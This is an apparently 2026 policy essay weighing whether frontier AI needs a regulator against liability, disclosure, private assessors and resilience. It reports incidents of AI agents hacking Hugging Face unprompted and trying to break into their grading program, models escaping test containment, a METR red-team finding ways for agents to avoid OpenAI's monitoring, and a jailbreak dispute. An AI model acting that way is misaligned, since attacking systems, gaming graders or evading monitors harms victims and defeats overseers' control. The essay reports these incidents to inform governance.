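The best recent evidence of danger comes from a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak route for models to find.

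AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is clearly high, though twelve successes in a row don't prove that it would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. The cost is also low enough for an ordinary criminal to afford. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

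The test conditions made the task easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login details. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search.

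AISI wrote that people should read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes the models' ability, since better instructions or more time could only reveal more of it. But the findings don't set a minimum for a criminal's chance of success against a real company, whose staff might notice the attack and stop it. Testing without safeguards is still relevant to policy, because thieves who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards.

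*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, reports a less dramatic but still large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't mean that these models can break into every system.

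The jump began in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Critics suspected exaggeration, so Epoch AI examined the public evidence on two abilities that people often confuse: finding a software flaw and exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to break in.

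Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well models exploit flaws. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more spending could explain much of the rise. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. They had already used several other AI tools, which had apparently left little to find.

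The July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is evidence of a different danger, because nobody had told the models to attack those targets. The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that the agents worked as a group and also tried to break into the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over many computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei gives no probability for this forecast, which runs to September 2027 and has not yet been tested by events.

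Other companies besides OpenAI have lost control of a test. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. This suggests the immediate problem was weak containment at the companies. An inspector could check containment without settling any argument about superintelligence.

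### What has happened outside the tests

Real attacks have so far done much less damage than these results might suggest. By mid-November, public records listed more than 100,000 software flaws for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. But Clubic reported that month that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Defenders found many of the new flaws by searching their own software, and most flaws are of little use to a criminal.

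Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit rises as the total grows. At 1.4%, they would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, roughly twice as many as the same share would have produced in 2025. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because a single flaw in widely used software can affect thousands of organisations.

The NCSC's warnings grew stronger during the autumn. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used familiar weaknesses, combining existing hacking software with cheap open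 models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. A regulator for frontier developers might help limit the resale, but it could do little about open models already in circulation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they conclude that governments should put much more effort into resilience, the ability of society to withstand attacks and recover from them. They think both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics pay too little attention to these practical limits.

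Kapoor and colleagues' argument counts more against Amodei's speed limit than against his concern about hacking. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, which suggests that full recursive self-improvement was not close. But Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Hacking is a task with an easily checked answer, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so Kapoor and colleagues' analysis would predict fast progress there.

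Slow institutions can also make the danger worse. A hospital that takes a year to replace an old computer system will be slow to adopt AI and slow to defend itself against attackers who use it. Better defences would help against every attacker, including one using a foreign open model, but a regulator would be better placed to deal with a company that can't contain its own AI agents.

### Three measures at the first two steps

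Incident reports, release testing with a veto, and general monitoring of computing could all have the same legitimate aim of preventing mass deaths or enormous economic damage. But officials must actually be pursuing that aim. A veto used to punish a company for its politics would fail the first step of the proportionality test, whatever the law said. The defined administrative process that Amodei demands is partly a safeguard against this.

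Incident reports are suitable because companies make similar mistakes. Last summer, an early report of one model escaping from a test could have led the other companies to check their own test environments. But reports can't prevent the first accident, and they depend on the developer noticing it. They may also arrive too late. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline a model could complete four such attacks in a row before the report was due.

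Release testing suits dangers that a test can reveal, such as hacking ability, and it need not be slow. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. The veto adds something only if officials might decide differently from the company. It would also have to cover internal use, as Amodei proposes, because the July incident happened during testing and a veto over public release would not have stopped it. The regulator would have to decide whether to judge a model with its safeguards on, which shows roughly what an ordinary customer could do with it, or off, which shows what could happen if someone stole it.

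General monitoring of computing is the measure least connected to the dangers seen so far. It could reveal a secret training run, but the worrying models of 2026 came from well-known companies that announced them. It would be even less useful against someone who uses a finished model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which would not stand out on a cloud bill, so to detect such use a provider would have to look at what its customers were doing.

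That might still be enough to pass the second step, because European courts don't set a high standard there. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice considered a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of almost everyone's communications. The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, even though some criminals would avoid leaving any. But it struck down the law for going further than was strictly necessary. General monitoring of computing would probably run into the same problem.

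### How likely a catastrophe would have to be

Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that. It is easier to calculate how likely one would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

expected yearly benefit = yearly probability of catastrophe × loss × share of the risk removed

The last two columns of the table give the lowest yearly probability of disaster at which each measure breaks even. The first assumes a loss of $300 billion, in line with Amodei's "hundreds of billions". The second assumes a pandemic that kills a million people, a loss of $13 trillion at $13 million a life. The costs and the share of risk each measure removes are invented.

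| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even, $300 billion loss | Break-even, million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | $20 million | 2% | 0.33% | 0.008% |
| Release testing with a veto | $1 billion | 15% | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| General monitoring of computing | $5 billion | 3% | 56% | 1.3% |

Someone who puts the yearly chance of a $300 billion cyber disaster at 0.1% should reject all three measures on these figures. At 1%, incident reports are worthwhile because their expected benefit is $60 million and they cost $20 million, but the veto is still not worth its cost. At 5%, the veto's expected benefit is more than twice its cost. People who agree about how well a regulator would work can therefore still disagree about whether to create one.

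The last column shows the risk of relying on expected loss alone. If the imagined disaster is large enough, even a tiny probability will justify almost anything, including general monitoring. The $5 billion also leaves out the loss of privacy for everyone whose computing the government would watch. A proportionality test partly guards against this reasoning. However large the disaster, general monitoring fails the necessity step if checks on only the largest training runs would remove the same 3% of the risk.

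The shares matter as much as the probabilities, and they depend on what would happen without a regulator. If lawsuits, disclosure rules or private assessors had already removed half the risk, the regulator would have half as much left to reduce, and each break-even probability in the table would double.

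## Whether liability, disclosure or private assessors would be enough

A regulator fails the necessity step of the proportionality test if something less restrictive would protect people at least as well. Four alternatives have serious supporters: lawsuits, disclosure laws, private assessors and stronger defences against attack. A government can use all four together, so a regulator is necessary only if it would protect people better than the four combined.

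### How product liability deters

In September 2026, David Sacks argued that the threat of lawsuits and pressure from the market already discipline Anthropic and OpenAI. He chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law or for an approval process that would supersede product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he describes the fear of AI as "becoming a panic".

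Liability deters carelessness by making a company pay for the harm it causes. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and the company would have to pay for all of it, the company should be willing to spend up to $10 million to remove the risk. No official has to work out which precaution is best, and a company whose models hurt nobody owes nothing.

American courts have begun to hear such cases. Garcia v. Character Technologies concerned a teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with a chatbot. It is one of several cases in which plaintiffs have relied on claims of product liability and defective design, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*.

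Lawsuits can also reveal what happens inside a company. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a complaint over the suicide of another teenager, Adam Raine. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly.

The law is less settled than Sacks suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) notes that courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product. Developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. The institute, an advocacy group, has drafted a state bill that would define frontier models as products and cancel such contracts.

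The European Union has already adopted rules that treat software as a product. They apply from 9 December 2026 and impose strict liability, which means that a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the software was defective. The rules don't cover damage to property used only for business, so if an AI agent wrecked a company's network, the company would need to rely on other law. The EU uses a regulator as well as liability, because the European Commission supervises developers under the AI Act.

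### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

A company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $20 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it could pay its victims at most 20 cents on the dollar. A 1% chance of such a disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion to the public but only $200 million to the company's owners, so they would have no financial reason to spend $300 million on preventing it.

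Ramakrishnan gives an example with three levels of precaution. A company has $5 billion in assets, and a possible disaster would do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns of the table add the cost of the precautions to the expected loss under strict liability.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to the company | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
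| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive precautions would be best for society, but the basic ones are cheapest for the company. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, works better here than strict liability because a careful company can avoid bankruptcy.

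That is partly true. If the advanced precautions were enough to satisfy a court, the company would choose them, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But it wouldn't spend $200 million on the comprehensive ones, even if a court were certain to excuse it afterwards.

The leading developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so the problem is smaller for them. However, much of an AI company's value comes from investors' hopes of future profit, and a disaster could destroy that value before any victim could claim it. Insurance would help, though a government would have to require it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from coverage.

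### Proof, near misses and the incentive not to look

A victim must also show that the model probably caused the harm. Suppose criminals use a model to break into 70 similar companies, and would have broken into 40 of them with older tools. The model made the difference in the other 30, or 43% of the break-ins. Because that is less than half, no victim could show that the model more likely than not made the difference, and all 70 could lose in court.

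In practice the evidence might be even worse, because an attacker can use several models, or an open model that leaves no records with its developer. A second draft bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove a defect, but would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

Compensation also depends on the actual harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did very little economic damage, so any claim would have been small, even if the incident could have ended much worse. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability may be the best tool for governing AI. Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, so that a company would pay for the risk of a disaster while it still had the money. A judge or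 jury would then have to estimate how close the incident came to disaster, which is much the same technical judgement that sceptics doubt a regulator can make.

Fear of lawsuits can discourage safety research. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the company knew, which can increase the damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because the companies hold most of the expertise on the risks. A company facing a ruinous judgment might also take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

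In 2024 Ramakrishnan published "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI" in the Wall Street Journal. The 2026 article still defends negligence law, but it concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. Because this change of view comes from a defender of liability, it is fairly good evidence that liability is not enough for the largest risks, though it remains a good remedy for smaller ones.

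### The first year of California's disclosure law

Disclosure laws try to bring out the information that lawsuits give companies a reason to avoid. Besides the published safety plans it is best known for, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessments before releasing it. Incident reports are normally due within 15 days, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

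California's SB 53 sets no particular standards for safety plans, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It only requires developers to explain how they deal with catastrophic risks, if they do. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 18 hours' revenue for any large developer.

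SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did badly in its first serious test, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

This gap is easy to close. The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

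Outsiders can't yet judge how well the rest of the reporting works. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The duty to publish an annual summary with anonymised figures begins only on 1 January 2027, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). There seems to have been no public enforcement action in the law's first eleven months, which could mean companies are complying or that the duties are hard to break.

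Employees could fill some of the gaps, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who noticed a danger while doing other work might not qualify.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still see SB 53 as a sensible first step because it produces evidence for later rules, but they want California to collect more information about serious incidents and strengthen independent assessment. A better disclosure law could define incidents more broadly and impose larger fines, but officials would still mostly be reading companies' accounts of themselves.

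### Ball's market in private oversight

Ball's 2025 proposal uses the threat of lawsuits to persuade companies to accept outside checks. A developer could volunteer for oversight by a private body that the government had authorised. If it met that body's standard of care, it would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with its models, while developers that stayed out would remain open to them. Several such bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

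Ball prefers this to a central regulator partly because he doubts that government rules can adapt quickly enough. His newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* argues that a safety standard written by the administration could become irrelevant within months. Developers also recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball now works at OpenAI, which would benefit from faster approval, but the CyberGym benchmark became obsolete about as fast as he says a government standard could.

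The plan's weakness is that immunity is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents. If bankruptcy and problems of proof already protect a developer from most claims after a catastrophe, it gains little from further protection, and a careless company may not bother to join. The plan would therefore work better for common misuse such as fraud, where lawsuits are a real threat, than for the rare disasters that are the main reason for wanting a regulator. It would also deprive some victims of participating companies of a legal remedy.

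### Who pays the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would require each of the very largest developers to hire a verification organisation, which could examine unredacted records and systems and question staff. The organisation would send its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

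Each developer would choose its own verifier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer might avoid one known to be strict.

King answers that the Commerce Department could take away the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work. The bill requires this if models the organisation has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

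Accounting shows how private assessment can go wrong. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved years of misleading accounts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

Experimental evidence also suggests that it matters who pays the auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut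 their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this approach. A company could not tie its yearly compliance auditor's pay to the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for verification organisations, and the GAO would report on their independence every year. But the developer would still choose the verifier. Congress could instead charge developers a fee and let the Under Secretary assign verifiers, which would remove much of the conflict of interest without giving officials any more information about the companies.

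Fully independent assessors are hard to find in such a small field. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the groups that test models, and that some of these founders may still own shares in their old employers. The groups also rely on those companies for access to their models. Sacks has also questioned METR's independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board.

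Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. This is an argument for heavy penalties for lying to inspectors, whether public or private, but not for preferring public inspectors, who would face the same technical limits.

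A harder problem is that an assessor's job involves more than technical checking. The FRONTIER Act treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A private firm might therefore have to decide whether faster medical research justified a small chance of mass death. The Under Secretary would approve the firm's methods in advance, but voters might reasonably expect someone accountable to them to make the decision itself.

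### A self-regulator for the industry

The industry could also police itself. FINRA, a private non-profit body, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), David Sacks attacks the idea of "a FINRA for AI". He expects such a body to begin with voluntary standards, become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage.

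The history of stockbroking partly supports him. Congress let brokers form a self-regulating association in 1938 and made membership compulsory for nearly all of them in 1983. But FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership, because a broker it expels can no longer do business with the public. An AI company could leave a voluntary body it disagreed with.

Sacks's concern about open models is reasonable too. If a standard required developers to watch for misuse, nobody could publish a model's weights and still comply, because a developer can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. Whether this happens depends on what the standards require, and a law could forbid the body to impose such a rule.

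### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside assessors access without a law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

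In November, OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay before publication.

Deep access can reveal problems that a company's published plan would not. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

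If a company cooperates, embedded evaluators can therefore do much of an inspector's work, and probably sooner than a new agency could. But an AI company can let an access agreement lapse or never sign one, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. An evaluator who finds an urgent danger can warn the company and perhaps the public, but can't order anyone to stop.

### Stronger defences

All these arrangements depend on reaching the developer, so only resilience helps much against foreign open models and stolen copies. Resilience against hacking includes quicker software updates and backups that an intruder can't reach. Resilience against biological attack includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and developing vaccines faster.

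Powerful models can also help defenders. Ramakrishnan suggests that once strong hacking ability is widespread, publishing a powerful model may help defenders more than attackers, though he treats the overall balance as an open question.

Finding a flaw is much easier than getting everyone to fix it. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the AI-discovered software flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a fix, and users would still have to install the fixes.

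Resilience measures can also be more restrictive than regulating AI developers. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and a law requiring them all to replace old computers would burden far more organisations than one requiring a handful of developers to undergo testing. DNA screening requires suppliers to check their customers. A government could restrict fewer people by paying for better defences instead of mandating them, but this would cost taxpayers more.

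### What still needs a public power

The alternatives would achieve several of a regulator's aims, but not all of them.

| Aim | What could achieve it without a regulator | What would still need a public power |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate people for smaller harms | Lawsuits | Ordinary courts |
| Learn about safety plans and accidents | A disclosure law that an attorney general enforces | Checks that reports are true and complete |
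| Examine a cooperative company | Embedded evaluators | Nothing, while cooperation lasts |
| Examine an unwilling company | Nothing reliable | A legal right of access |
| Keep private assessors honest | Professional standards and reputation | Licensing, and perhaps assigning assessors to companies |
| Limit harm from open or foreign models | Stronger defences | Public money, and perhaps security duties for hospitals and utilities |
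| Halt a dangerous model when its developer refuses | Nothing | A binding order from an official or a court |

A government needs some power to compel access and to stop a model, but it doesn't need a large agency for this. An attorney general could ask a court to order both, and an American judge can issue a temporary order within a day. The judge would need evidence that the company was breaking an existing law, and that evidence would probably have to come from someone who already had access.

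The least restrictive arrangement likely to work would therefore require developers to give independent assessors access, have a public official receive the assessors' findings, and include a narrow power to halt a model. It is much harder to show that every frontier model needs a licence, because assessors with good access could identify the few that might need stopping.

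## Government control without a regulator: the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, although the country had no AI regulator and Congress had passed no law for stopping a frontier model. President Trump had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's AI order and promised light regulation, so the United States is a good test of the assumption, common among opponents of a regulator, that without one the state would mostly leave developers alone.

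### What the Pentagon could do with Claude

The first conflict arose from a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides could not agree on how the military might use Anthropic's Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Those purposes could have included a good deal of surveillance, because American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers, and a capable model could combine scattered records into detailed profiles.

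In February, Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for Pentagon work. Anthropic can still sell to everyone else.

The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, causing it to refuse national-security tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted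 by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The concern is sensible because an army can't rely on a tool that its supplier might disable during an operation. Cancelling the contract would have removed much of the risk, although a contractor that depended on Claude for military work could have reintroduced it. Of the government's actions against AI companies in 2026, this one had the clearest route of appeal, but the first of these rulings still came about six months after the dispute became public.

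The dispute also reverses the usual fear about surveillance. The developer tried to limit what the state could do with its product, and the state used its power as a customer against the developer. A regulator that only checked developers' safety work would have had no authority over the dispute.

### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the model's hacking ability convinced parts of the administration that they needed to see powerful models early. According to Mondaq, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, on 30 April. It also drafted an executive order on voluntary testing, which Trump nearly abandoned.

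The White House cancelled the signing in May, about three hours before the ceremony, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary testing would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release. The signed order allows 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

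The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives an intelligence agency a central role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of these provisions authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

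Much of the order deals with defence against hackers. The Treasury, for example, must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Other provisions should help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

An executive order directs the president's departments and can't by itself require a company to submit to testing. A developer can't tell in advance whether its model is covered, because the threshold is classified. The White House has also withheld the finished testing framework since August. Section 5(c) rules out any new right that a company could enforce in court.

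These gaps matter little if a developer can decline without consequences. The law firm Jones Walker argued that the framework lacked the feature that separates oversight from observation, "the ability to say no". That was true of the order alone, but the disclaimer in section 3(c) covers only that section. Section 5(a) preserves every power departments have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

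### The letter that shut down Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world and including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, the Miami Herald reported.

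Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to check every user's nationality, a difficulty cloud companies also faced under the 2024 identification proposal. A regulator with the power to suspend a model for all users would avoid this problem, which arises because export law applies specifically to foreigners. An emergency measure imposed without a regulator could therefore have led to more monitoring of ordinary users than the FRONTIER Act would.

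The letter was what export officials call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish these letters, and it had never used one so broadly.

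### The case for the shutdown and against it

Officials gave more than one reason for the shutdown. The letter referred to possible use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a more specific account from Sacks. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. An official also said the government needed several weeks to strengthen its own systems, according to *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (RedState,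 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes nearly all of this. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. It also said government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before the launch.

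Outsiders can't settle this, because the government has not published its technical evidence. Needing a few weeks to repair government systems is a respectable reason for a short delay, and the models' hacking ability was a real concern. But if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone while GPT-5.5 stayed available. A regulator required to publish even a summary of its reasons would have had to address this.

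Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was the job of the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter. Kessler said a letter of this kind does not need their approval.

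### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis was weak in places. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited both a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries. But the letter restricted foreigners from every country, including allies, and did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

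More fundamentally, someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer may not have received an export. Under American rules, a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, but a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

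The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive. The same rules don't count giving a foreigner a program's object code (the version computers run) as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. That theory would support blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

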